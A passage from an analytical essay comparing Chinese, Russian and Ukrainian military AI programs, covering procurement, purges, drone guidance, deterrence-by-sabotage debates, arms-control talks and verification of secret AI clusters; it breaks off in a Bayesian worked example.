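Some of the PLA's requests had little to do with American forces. It wanted software to predict social unrest, recognize people by their walk, recover deleted data from phones and detect attempts to view foreign websites. The PLA serves the Communist Party and has internal security duties, so some of this demand probably comes from the party's fear of its own citizens. South Africa's Project Coast also targeted both foreign and domestic enemies.

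Many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. The PLA seems to be trying many things cheaply and expecting some to fail. A six-month project has little time to acquire staff and defenders, so bureaucratic momentum is more likely to build in the institutes that win repeated contracts. The requests show what the PLA wanted, but not whether suppliers delivered anything that worked or whether any unit uses it.

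The People's Liberation Army (PLA) began requesting Chinese companies' language models soon after the models became popular. A Reuters investigation in the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on three years of procurement documents and concludes that the PLA is adopting commercial language models. It also mentions requests for DJI drones and Unitree robot dogs.

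These purchases fit the capacity explanation. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, so no military planner could have built a program around its models much earlier. The PLA wanted the models because a civilian company had already made them.

### Who sells AI to the PLA

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defense work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines the PLA's AI suppliers. It identifies 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and looks closely at the 338 organizations that won at least two.

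| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Total value, where known | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | Not listed here | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Firms reporting no state ownership | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Private firms won the most contracts, but state companies received about 63 percent of the money. The leading state company, China Electronics Technology Group, already made military radars and command systems, and it won 90 contracts. Established arms makers have therefore kept a strong position in the new field of military AI.

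McFaul and colleagues also found that each kind of supplier won just over 60 percent of the contracts it was known to have bid on, and took this as a sign that private firms can compete. This is weak evidence, because they selected only suppliers that had won at least twice and the notices list only the three best bidders, both of which raise the measured success rates. The public contracts probably overstate the role of private firms, because the PLA advertises partly to reach companies it doesn't already know, while established suppliers can receive classified work without any public notice.

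The notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million over the two years, which is small compared with China's military spending, estimated at several hundred billion dollars a year. The number of awards rose by about a fifth, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

A small contract can still be worth winning because it can lead to private invitations to bid for more work, often at better margins than civilian work offers. Registered military suppliers also receive subsidies and a better reputation. iFlytek Digital, which grew out of a speech recognition company, won 20 contracts, including one for a translation system. No other private firm won as many.

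Universities have similar reasons to take part. Seven of them, known as the Seven Sons of National Defense, have long worked for the military, and together they won 114 contracts. Civilian universities are now joining them. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* reports that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public defense contracts related to AI in 2023 and 2024. One was for a "kill web" at sea, a network that connects sensors to weapons to find and strike ships. Others involved drone swarms and underwater drone designs.

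This pattern predates DeepSeek. In an earlier study of contracts from 2020, CSET identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment, most of them private technology companies founded after 2010. Many had nevertheless received equipment, staff, information or capital from the state, directly or indirectly.

### The purges

Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, and he has been removing many of its senior officers. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals whom the party had officially purged since 2022, and another 65 who had missed meetings they should have attended or had otherwise fallen under suspicion. Together these officers had held about 52 percent of the PLA's senior posts. Of the 35 officers Xi had promoted to the top rank since 2020, 29 had lost their positions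 or probably had.

Corruption in weapons purchasing was a major cause of the early cases. The Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles, suffered most, and investigators examined its purchases going back to 2015. ISDP's *From Graft to Command Discipline?* (2026) shows that two of the most prominent officers to fall, Li Shangfu and Zhang Youxia, had run the Equipment Development Department, which manages weapons development. In May 2026 a court sentenced Li and another former defense minister, Wei Fenghe, to death for bribery, with a reprieve, according to Confirmado's *La Justicia de China condena a muerte a dos exministros de Defensa* (2026).

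Reuters' *China sentences former defence industry regulator to 10 years for graft* (2026) reports that Zhang Jianhua, a former deputy head of China's defense industry regulator, illegally took more than 55 million yuan (about $8 million) between 2008 and 2025. The court said that he used his positions to help people with official approvals and investments. The regulator had a center for reviewing military projects, but Zhang ran it for at least part of the time he was taking bribes.

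Later charges were more political. In September 2026 the party expelled Zhang Youxia, long considered Xi's closest military ally, and Liu Zhenli, who had run the joint staff. The accusations included forming cliques and factions (Ruberry, *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'*, 2026). Five of the commission's seven seats were still empty that month, and the only general left was Zhang Shengmin, who oversees military discipline (The Straits Times, *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability*, 2026). The party promoted him to the Politburo in October (Wu, *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*, 2026).

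Xi clearly has the power to dismiss anyone, which supports Krasner's argument that officials depend on the leader. But Xi had been fighting corruption since 2012 and had chosen many of these officers himself, so being able to appoint them did not mean he knew how they were spending the money. The purges may also make honest reporting less likely. A Chinese officer who has watched dozens of superiors disappear has as much reason to hide a failure as Saddam Hussein's nuclear officials had. No public evidence shows whether this has happened in an AI project.

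The purges' effect on military AI is hard to judge. AI contracts increased in 2024 while the purges were under way, so the effort doesn't seem to have depended on a few powerful patrons. But the worst losses came in 2025, after the contract data end. As of February 2026, the leaders of the new Cyberspace Force were still in their posts, as were the commanders of two other new forces, for space and information systems.

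Adoption may suffer more than pursuit, because it requires experienced commanders to change how different services fight together. Lin and colleagues found that routine operations continued but complicated ones slowed. In 2024 the PLA began large exercises around Taiwan three or four days after an event that angered Beijing. In 2025 it took 19 days on one occasion and 12 on another.

Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA wants AI to advise commanders partly because it distrusts its officers' judgment. The party's purges could increase that demand, because they have removed many experienced officers, including Zhang Youxia, the most senior officer who had seen combat.

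### What drives the Chinese effort?

American military power is the most visible influence on what the PLA wants AI to do, but American AI programs are a less convincing explanation for China's interest in military AI. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017, and China published its national AI plan that July. Three months is a short time to produce a plan for the whole economy in response to another country's program. China probably would have pursued military AI without Maven, although American progress may have made the work more urgent.

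Party directives explain why so many parts of the PLA are asking for AI at once. When Xi tells the armed forces to speed up intelligentization, an officer can show obedience by requesting an AI project, even if their unit doesn't need one. Outsiders can't easily tell these requests from useful ones.

Suppliers' interests explain why 3,789 organizations appeared as bidders, but there is little sign that firms or institutes persuaded the party to start pursuing military AI. China has no known equivalent of Ovchinnikov's memorandum. One may exist, since the public documents begin only after the PLA has decided to buy something.

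### Russia before 2022

In 2017 President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Russia already had the Advanced Research Foundation, created in 2012 and often compared to DARPA. In March 2018 the Defense Ministry, the science ministry and the Academy of Sciences produced a ten-point plan for AI. That June Putin ordered the creation of Era, a military technology campus on the Black Sea where conscripts with scientific training would do research.

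The most heavily advertised products of this period were robots. Russia tested the Uran-9, a small unmanned tank, in Syria in 2018. Russian military researchers later reported that its operators had repeatedly lost contact with it and could control it only from a few hundred meters away, rather than the intended several kilometers. Officials announced its entry into service anyway, but it has hardly appeared in the war in Ukraine.

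### What the war led Russia to field

After the full-scale invasion of February 2022, Russia came to rely on cheaper and less autonomous weapons. It bought Shahed attack drones from Iran and then built its own version. It also heavily used the Lancet, an exploding drone made by the Russian company ZALA. ZALA has advertised automatic target recognition for the Lancet, but outsiders have not established how well the feature works or how often crews rely on it.

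In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described another Russian drone, the V2U, which it said could find and choose targets by itself. It reported that the drone used an American Nvidia processor on a Chinese-made computer. Ukraine wants tighter sanctions, so it has a reason to publicize foreign parts, but investigators can check components from a wreck more easily than what the software does. If the report is right, Russia depended on imported computer hardware for one of its most autonomous weapons, despite a decade of plans for domestic technology.

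Some of Russia's most effective changes did not involve AI. In 2024 its forces began using drones controlled through long fiber-optic cables, which radio jamming can't affect. One well-known model came from a volunteer-backed group in Novgorod rather than a major arms company.

Russia built new institutions during the war. The Defense Ministry had an AI department by August 2022, about six months into the invasion. In 2024 it set up Rubicon, a center that tests drone tactics and sends its own crews to the front, and in November 2025 an officer announced that a separate branch for unmanned forces was in place. These changes followed battlefield needs much more closely than the 2018 plans had.

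Russian soldiers needed drones that could resist jamming because their government had sent them into Ukraine. Adopting these drones made sense for the soldiers, but it doesn't show that the wider effort made Russia safer, so it supports deterrence logic less than it might seem to.

### AI guidance in Ukrainian drones

Ukraine has adopted AI mainly to counter Russian jamming. A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera, and Russian jammers try to break the radio link. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, describes Ukraine's responses in an interview, Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. One is a fiber-optic cable, which can break. Another is "last-mile autonomy," in which software guides the drone through the last kilometer or so if the link fails.

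In the simplest version, the pilot picks a target on the screen, and the software tracks it from one video frame to the next and steers the drone to keep it in view. This is a much narrower ability than searching an area and deciding what to attack. Some systems also compare the camera image with a library of permitted targets, which Horowitz describes as an early form of the more autonomous weapons now possible.

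Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed for each hit falls from nearly seven to between one and two. That could justify a much more expensive drone, but the figures are rough, come from people close to the programs and may not hold in bad weather or against hidden targets.

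Drones with AI features were still rare in Ukraine in 2024. By Bondar's account, they made up about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones the country bought that year, or about half of one percent. In July 2025 Auterion, a company with offices in the United States and Germany, said it would deliver 33,000 AI guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million. At roughly $1,500 each, a kit could cost more than the simple drone that carried it. The Ukrainian Defense Ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small piloted drones that year, so the kits would have equipped fewer than one in a hundred.

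The threat therefore created strong demand for AI guidance, but money and technology limited how fast it spread. Officials said in 2025 that Ukrainian factories could make far more weapons than the government could afford. Drones controlled through fiber-optic cable could also avoid jamming, so even under this threat Ukraine did not need AI in every drone.

The most famous Ukrainian drone attack shows how much the public record depends on officials. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks hidden inside Russia and attacked several air bases. The service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and said that AI could take over when a drone lost its signal. American officials estimated that about 20 aircraft had been hit and around 10 destroyed. Video confirmed heavy damage but could not show how much of it was due to AI.

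### New units and outsiders

Much of Ukraine's drone effort began outside the Defense Ministry. Volunteers formed Aerorozvidka in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, and helped develop Delta, a digital map that lets units share the positions of enemy forces. In April 2023 the government started Brave1, which gives grants to defense technology companies and connects them with military users. Its main backers included the digital ministry under Mykhailo Fedorov, who became defense minister in January 2026.

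Ukraine also relied on foreign companies for capabilities it lacked. It used Palantir's software to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence, and the Belfer Center credits this with helping Ukrainian forces strike accurately during the liberation of Kherson in 2022.

In 2024 Ukraine created the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military. Robert Brovdi, its commander since June 2025, traded grain before the war and then built up his own drone unit. The government also set up a system that awards units points for hits they can confirm on video. Units spend the points on equipment in an online market, so a drone that soldiers find useless should lose customers quickly. The system may also lead crews to prefer targets that are easy to film.

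Ukraine is the clearest case of a threat driving adoption. The danger was not exaggerated, but organizational drivers still affected how quickly Ukraine responded. The whole army faced the same invasion, yet senior commanders at first resisted small drones. Volunteers, new units and small companies moved first because they were less committed to older ways of fighting.

### Comparing the three

| Question | China | Russia | Ukraine |
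|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it? | Party leaders set the goal; the origin of most projects is unknown | State bodies before 2022; units and volunteers also did afterward | Often soldiers, volunteers and small firms |
| Did a plan for use come first? | A broad doctrine did; war plans are secret | Apparently not for the robots; wartime drones met an immediate need | Yes, in the sense that crews needed to get past jamming |
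| Did effort follow the threat? | Partly, but classified spending is unknown | Loosely before 2022; closely afterward | Yes, within the limits of money and supplies |
| Was there independent review? | None is visible, and bribery compromised an official reviewer | None is visible, though combat exposed failures | Combat results, the press and foreign donors provided some |
| What sustains it? | Party goals and rivalry with the United States | The war and new drone organizations | The war and foreign support |

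Secrecy leaves the largest gaps in the public record for China. Its public procurement requests are surprisingly detailed, but classified contracts are missing, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the systems work. Observers sometimes have to work out even who the commanders are. The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reports that observers identified the new heads of regional commands from insignia and seating arrangements at a meeting in Beijing.

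The missing information about Russia includes how much the ministry spent on its AI plans and whether anyone at Era or the Advanced Research Foundation contributed to weapons now at the front. Ukraine conceals how many AI-guided drones it has in service and how often they hit their targets, because Russia would use the information. Ukraine's successes are also easier to find than its failures, because manufacturers want buyers and the government wants foreign support.

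Nobody yet knows what will end these programs. Russia and Ukraine have both created drone branches to fight the current war, and when it ends, the officers in those branches will have a career interest in keeping them.

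## What each explanation forecasts for military AI

Russia and Ukraine will face less danger when their war ends, so deterrence logic predicts that their drone branches will shrink. The organizational explanation predicts that officers in those branches will find new reasons to keep them. The capacity explanation predicts that the branches' size will depend on what each country can afford. These forecasts test the explanations more fairly than past cases do, because nobody knows the outcomes yet.

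### Twelve programs compared

| Program | Who proposed it? | Plan for use before the money? | Did effort follow the threat? | Independent review? | What ended or sustained it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | Scientists and the general running the old program | None found | Loosely | Almost none | Mainly economic collapse |
| Manhattan Project | Scientists who feared Germany | No detailed plan | Not as Germany faded, though Japan remained | None on whether to continue | War with Japan, then Soviet rivalry |
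| American germ weapons | War Department civilians | No detailed plan | Partly | Yes, in 1969 | A new president's decision |
| Iraqi germ weapons | Saddam, then a professor | Apparently not | Mostly | None known | Defeat and inspectors |
| Project Coast | Generals and Basson | No | Poorly | None that worked | New leaders and the end of white rule |
| India's 1974 test | Nuclear scientists | No | Ten years late | Very little | Scientists revived it after 1971 |
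| Strategic Computing | DARPA managers | No | No | Partial and late | Budget cuts and departing managers |
| Soviet answer to SDI | Defense industry | Only for the 1987 countermeasures | Somewhat | Partial | Arms talks, then collapse |
| American military AI | Overworked analysts (Maven), then Pentagon leaders | For Maven, but not Replicator | Unevenly | Partial | Too early to say |
| Chinese military AI | Party leaders set the goal | A broad doctrine | Partly | None visible | Party goals and American rivalry |
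| Russian military AI | State bodies, later also units and volunteers | Not for the early robots | Closely after 2022 | None visible | The war and new drone units |
| Ukrainian military AI | Soldiers, volunteers and small firms | Yes | Yes, as money allowed | Some | The war and foreign support |

Most of these programs got money before anyone had worked out how to use the weapon. This is weaker evidence for organizational drivers than it seems, because a government that fears a rival is ahead may sensibly fund research first and write the doctrine later, as the United States did when it began the Manhattan Project.

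Reviews rarely stopped a weapons program. Outside experts examined several, but only the American germ program ended after a formal review of whether the country needed the weapon.

The programs differ most in how closely effort followed the threat. It did so closely where soldiers were using the weapon in combat, as in Ukraine, but only loosely where they weren't, as in Biopreparat. Iraq is an exception because effort followed the threat closely under Saddam's personal control, even though Iraq never used its germ weapons in battle. The known cases may not be typical, so the table can't show how often each pattern occurs.

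### Forecasts that could prove wrong

| Question | Deterrence logic | Organizational drivers | Capacity explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which states start large programs? | States with dangerous rivals, even poor ones | States whose AI offices, laboratories or drone units want a larger mission | Rich states with strong AI industries, even safe ones |
| Which applications get money first? | Answers to a particular enemy's weapons | Tools that help an existing service or justify a new office | Whatever companies already sell |
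| What happens if a rival slows down? | Spending falls once leaders find out | Spending holds, and officials cite another reason | Little, unless money or skills change |
| Would states cheat on a ban? | Yes, if they can't tell whether rivals are complying | Yes, if the agency running the program also reports on compliance | Yes, if civilian industry makes cheating cheap |
| What ends a program? | A change abroad | A new leader or the defeat of its patrons | A shortage of money or skills |

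The share of its military budget that a state spends on AI is a better test than whether it has a program at all, because nearly every armed force will buy some AI, if only for logistics. Spain has a larger economy than Poland, but Poland is much closer to the Russian threat. If Spain gave AI a larger share of its military budget than Poland did over the next five years, deterrence logic would have failed a reasonable test. Analysts would first have to agree on what counts as AI spending, which no government reports consistently.

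So far, the quick American and Chinese purchases of language models favor the capacity forecast, while spending on defenses against drones favors deterrence logic.

A rival's slowdown would distinguish the explanations most clearly. Suppose American intelligence concluded that China had cut its military AI spending by a third. If deterrence drives American spending, budget requests should fall within about three annual budgets, allowing time for existing contracts to run out. If requests stayed level while officials began talking about Iran or Russia, that would favor the organizational explanation. The public part of the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy names no rival, so officials could change their justification without rewriting it.

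All three explanations predict that some states would cheat on a ban that had no inspections, so cheating alone would be little evidence for any one of them. How states cheated would be better evidence. A state acting from fear should become more willing to stop as inspections improve. An organization protecting itself is more likely to look for a category the ban left out, as the US Army did with toxins in 1969.

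### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies deterrence logic to AI. It considers what states would do as a rival approached superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. A state that alone had such a system might invent new weapons quickly enough to dominate every other state, perhaps even those with nuclear arsenals. Its rivals couldn't rely on promises of good behavior, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. Each state would expect its own project to be sabotaged and would therefore hold back.

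They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. But under MAIM, states threaten to act first instead of retaliating. The sabotage would start with spying and covert interference, and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and wider hostilities. The clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

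Critics doubt that such threats would work. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from MIRI, a research institute that favors halting the development of superintelligence, lists seven conditions for deterrence. A state must be unable to take the forbidden step without crossing the red line, and its rival must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The rival must also be able and willing to carry out its threat. The punishment must outweigh the gain, and the threatened leaders must respond to costs and benefits.

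MAIM has trouble with several of these. AI takes over research gradually, so a recursion may not be recognizable on any single day. A state would also need inspections to know when to attack, but it is supposed to obtain those inspections by threatening to attack. Sabotage may only cause delay. The essay estimates that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected just 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

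Delay may not be enough to deter a state from racing. Let *G* be the gain from succeeding, *C* the loss from trying and being sabotaged compared with never trying, and *s* the chance that sabotage stops the project for good. On average, racing is worthwhile if (1 − *s*) × *G* is greater than *s* × *C*. If *G* is 100 and *C* is 10, sabotage has to work more than about 91 percent of the time to make racing not worthwhile. If *C* is also 100, sabotage has to work only more than half the time, but imposing a loss that large probably means attacking much more than a data center.

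Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raised the extreme version of this problem, in which a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys. *C* is then close to zero, and almost any chance of success makes racing worthwhile, though leaders who dislike risk might still hold back.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race. A rival would have to spend money protecting its data centers, and might avoid the riskiest methods. They also say most of the dangers critics describe come from racing toward superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. These are fair replies to some complaints, but they don't show that the threat would stop a determined state.

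Each side also has to know what the other is doing. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), points out that counting chips and data centers can miss better algorithms. In January 2025, China's DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that cost much less to develop than American competitors. American analysts could also make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service and taking it for a bid for superintelligence. Critics also worry that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, though Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years.

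Better protection for AI projects could make matters worse. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if the projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state safely disarm a nuclear rival. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect systems from networks. If he is right, the gain from winning the race is smaller than MAIM assumes. Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming strike could still lead a state to attack first, even if such a strike would not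 work.

Like Allison's Model I, MAIM treats each state as a single actor that sees a danger and responds to it. In practice, leaders would learn about a rival's project from intelligence agencies, which can mislead them, as Soviet leaders learned. Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede that organizations matter. When critics said governments might lack the foresight for sabotage, Hendrycks and Khoja replied that spies and cyber commands "do not need much excuse" to prepare it, because it is already their job. But agencies that prepare attacks so readily may also recommend them on little evidence.

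MAIM makes a testable forecast that as one country's companies hand more AI research to AI, its rivals will issue explicit threats or begin sabotage. According to the MIRI essay, nobody has yet seen much of either beyond export controls. Sabotage could be happening in secret, so the lack of visible action is only weak evidence against the theory, but it will become stronger evidence if it continues as AI improves.

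Other writers accept the danger but would respond differently. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making American AI systems harder to disable and preparing defenses against a rival's AI, whoever gets ahead. The MIRI essay would draw the line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power.

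### What it takes to adopt AI

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, offers a better version of the capacity explanation, adoption-capacity theory. In this theory, how a military innovation spreads depends on its financial and organizational requirements. The financial requirement depends on the cost per unit and whether the technology is commercial or purely military. The organizational requirement depends on how much the innovation disrupts what a military sees as its main task, or threatens the status of people such as fighter pilots.

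His favorite example is the aircraft carrier. Britain's navy invented it in 1918, but because it was the best in the world with battleships, it used the planes to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a floating airfield. Britain had the money and the technology, so a forecast based only on those would have wrongly favored its navy.

Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a particular weapon. Because AI has many uses, his theory's forecasts vary by use. Translation, image recognition and planning software are cheap to buy and leave most jobs intact, so they should spread quickly, and the first adopters should not stay ahead for long. Drone swarms that replace crewed aircraft should spread slowly, even among rich countries. If computing power becomes expensive enough, the most advanced systems could remain limited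 to a few states.

The record since 2018 mostly supports Horowitz. Language models reached the American and Chinese militaries quickly, while the obstacles Steckler describes have held back autonomous drones. But Horowitz's theory is no longer a pure capacity explanation, because half of it concerns organizations. That half lets it explain why a rich state might be slow to adopt AI, which capacity alone can't explain.

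### Can organizations explain both haste and delay?

The main objection to the organizational explanation is that it seems to fit any outcome. It attributes both the Soviet Union's rush to build germ weapons and the US Army's resistance to drones to organizational interests. If it explains fast and slow programs equally well, it can't forecast whether a new program will be fast or slow.

One possible answer is that new offices push a technology because their existence depends on it, while established services resist whatever threatens their roles. The early resistance to small drones in Ukraine and Replicator's trouble with the services both fit this answer. Andrew Imbrie's War on the Rocks essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (2019) adds the example of the X-47B, an experimental drone that the US Navy declined to turn into a permanent program. Following Horowitz, Imbrie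 contrasts the drone with software that sorts surveillance video, which threatens few jobs.

This answer also explains why Army aviators resisted drones in general but wanted to keep the Shadow. They were protecting the role of the helicopter pilot, who stayed in charge when the drone was used only to assist.

Other cases show that an organization's age matters less than whether the technology threatens its role. Old Soviet ministries eagerly proposed space weapons after 1983 because the label brought money to projects they already had. China's leading state electronics company has won many AI contracts because the work suits the radar and command systems it already makes. A new office can also push hard for a technology and lose its independence, as the Pentagon's Joint AI Center did when it merged with other offices. Neither version can explain the Indian case, in which Vikram Sarabhai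 opposed the bomb and stopped work on it at the agency that stood to gain most.

The better rule is that organizations support technology that helps with their current work and resist technology that would replace them. This rule came from cases whose outcomes were already known, so it needs a new test. Before Congress settles the 2027 budget, two analysts could independently rate each AI project by how many jobs it would take from a service's most influential group, such as pilots. They could then check what the services request in 2030. If the projects that threaten the most jobs had grown as fast as the others without orders from above, the rule would be wrong.

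Imbrie also offers four conditions for when bureaucracies matter:

- They matter less in a crisis, when people defer to the president.
- They have more influence over drafting and carrying out policies than over setting the agenda or making the final choice.
- Career officials defend their organizations more than political appointees do.
- Bureaucracies matter less when a government is deciding whether to use force and more when it is dividing up money.

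In 2019 he expected bureaucracies to shape military AI because there was no crisis, leaders understood little about the technology, and the Pentagon planned to spend less than $1 billion on AI in 2020. By 2026 the United States was fighting Iran, and Hegseth, a political appointee, was driving the AI program himself. Both changes should reduce the bureaucracies' influence. But the Pentagon is still arguing over how to carry out the plan and who will pay for it, and those disputes should still give bureaucracies a great deal of influence.

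The first condition is the weakest. The Manhattan Project had plenty of momentum during a world war, and some Ukrainian commanders resisted drones during an invasion. A leader's attention seems to matter more than the crisis itself, which is closer to Krasner's view.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command should be a good test. If momentum is strong, the command will outlast Hegseth, and its officers will defend its budget under a secretary who cares less about drones. If a successor can close it with little resistance, Hegseth's patronage mattered more than the organization he built.

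### Why AI is not like germ weapons

Much of the history behind these forecasts concerns germ weapons, but AI differs from them in five ways. Private companies develop the most capable systems. Civilians want the technology, so the companies would keep improving it even if every defense ministry stopped funding it. AI is useful to soldiers, while Cross and Carus think most governments gave up germ weapons because they seemed nearly useless. The largest AI models need huge data centers, whereas a germ laboratory looks like any other laboratory. And no treaty bans military AI, so a state doesn't have to deny that its program exists.

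The first two differences make capacity more important for AI than it was for Biopreparat, whose leaders had to pay to create skills the country lacked. They also mean that a government could cut its military program and restart it cheaply a few years later, using whatever companies had built in the meantime. AI's usefulness counts both for and against the organizational explanation. Combat can expose a bad weapon in weeks, but supporters of a useful technology have a good argument for keeping its weak projects along with the strong ones.

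### Talks in A Coruña and Geneva

Governments have tried to agree on rules for military AI, with little success among the strongest powers. In February 2026, 85 countries attended the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) was meant to put the principles of the two earlier summits into practice. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

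Only 35 countries signed the declaration at first. The number later rose to 45, according to the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), but more than 60 had endorsed the previous summit's document. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that this was the first REAIM document without the support of either the United States or China. Russia and Israel did not sign either. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reports that tension between Washington and its European allies made some of those allies reluctant to sign joint agreements, so not every country that hesitated was protecting a weapon. Ukraine signed while using AI-guided drones in combat, which suggests that the document required little of its signatories.

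The United Nations talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. In September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining them, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November they met in Geneva to decide what to do next. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating a treaty.

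The conference worked by consensus, so any country could block an agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened over the final days, from a proposal for a binding protocol to one for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements." At about two in the morning on the last day, Russia still objected to the word "negotiate," and by half past three the delegates had replaced it with "elaborate." Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome, which was two more years of discussion and no commitment to binding rules.

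Deterrence logic explains this fairly well, since the states most likely to fight each other with these weapons were the least willing to limit them. Russia had been open about its reluctance. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who told the UN in 2023 that many delegations cared most about human control, but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different." In November, Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The lack of instructions could have been bureaucratic delay or a convenient excuse.

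The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and cheated on it in laboratories, which a state can hide for twenty years. Russia's refusal in 2026 even to negotiate a ban on autonomous weapons makes sense if it expects to use them openly. Violations of such a ban would be harder to hide, because an enemy can collect a drone's wreckage the morning after an attack.

### Could a state hide a large AI project?

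If states did agree to limit AI, they would need ways to detect cheating. The historical record is discouraging. Cross and Carus recall that a former head of the US National Intelligence Council called the misjudgment of the Soviet germ weapons program the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

Large AI projects should be easier to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining satellite and infrared images, information from suppliers of data center equipment, and inspections of suspicious sites. Inspectors could also check building plans for hidden rooms, as they do at nuclear plants. A company that claimed to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather forecasts would attract questions. According to the paper, a well-guarded underwater data center might still escape notice.

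Electricity use is a useful clue to a secret AI cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. A state could supply that secretly, since the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate as much. Each year, new chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as the year before. If that rate continued, a cluster with the same computing power would need only about 12 megawatts after five years. The paper estimates that about 500 data centers already have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so the secret cluster would be hard to pick out by its electricity use, though the leading open projects would be much larger by then.

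*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concludes that spying from a distance can detect large construction, unusual power use and hardware imports, but is poor at finding violations in software. The same servers could run a shopping service one day and plan air strikes the next. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspections intrusive enough to catch cheating would also expose military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree to make military systems visibly different from civilian ones, with separate hardware or markings. That would work only if the military wanted outsiders to recognize its systems, and much of the American drone program is classified.

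Whistleblowers and defectors may be the best source of information about a secret program, and they can reveal it without satellite imagery. The defector Vladimir Pasechnik gave Britain its first inside account of Biopreparat. A large AI project would employ many people with good job offers elsewhere, so it might have more trouble keeping its secrets than a closed Soviet city did.

### How much should one observation change our minds?

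If a rival clearly fell behind in military AI but American spending on military AI held steady for three years, an analyst could use Bayes' rule to work out how much to change the probability of each explanation. The analyst would multiply each explanation's starting probability by the chance of seeing steady spending if that explanation is the main one, then divide each result by their sum.

The numbers here are invented. The analyst starts out slightly favoring the threat explanation, but allows a 30 percent chance that spending would stay steady even if threats were the main driver, because contracts take time to end.

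| Main driver | Starting belief | Chance of steady spending | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 40% | 30% | 0.12 | 21% |
| Organizations | 30% | 80% | 0.24 | 42% |
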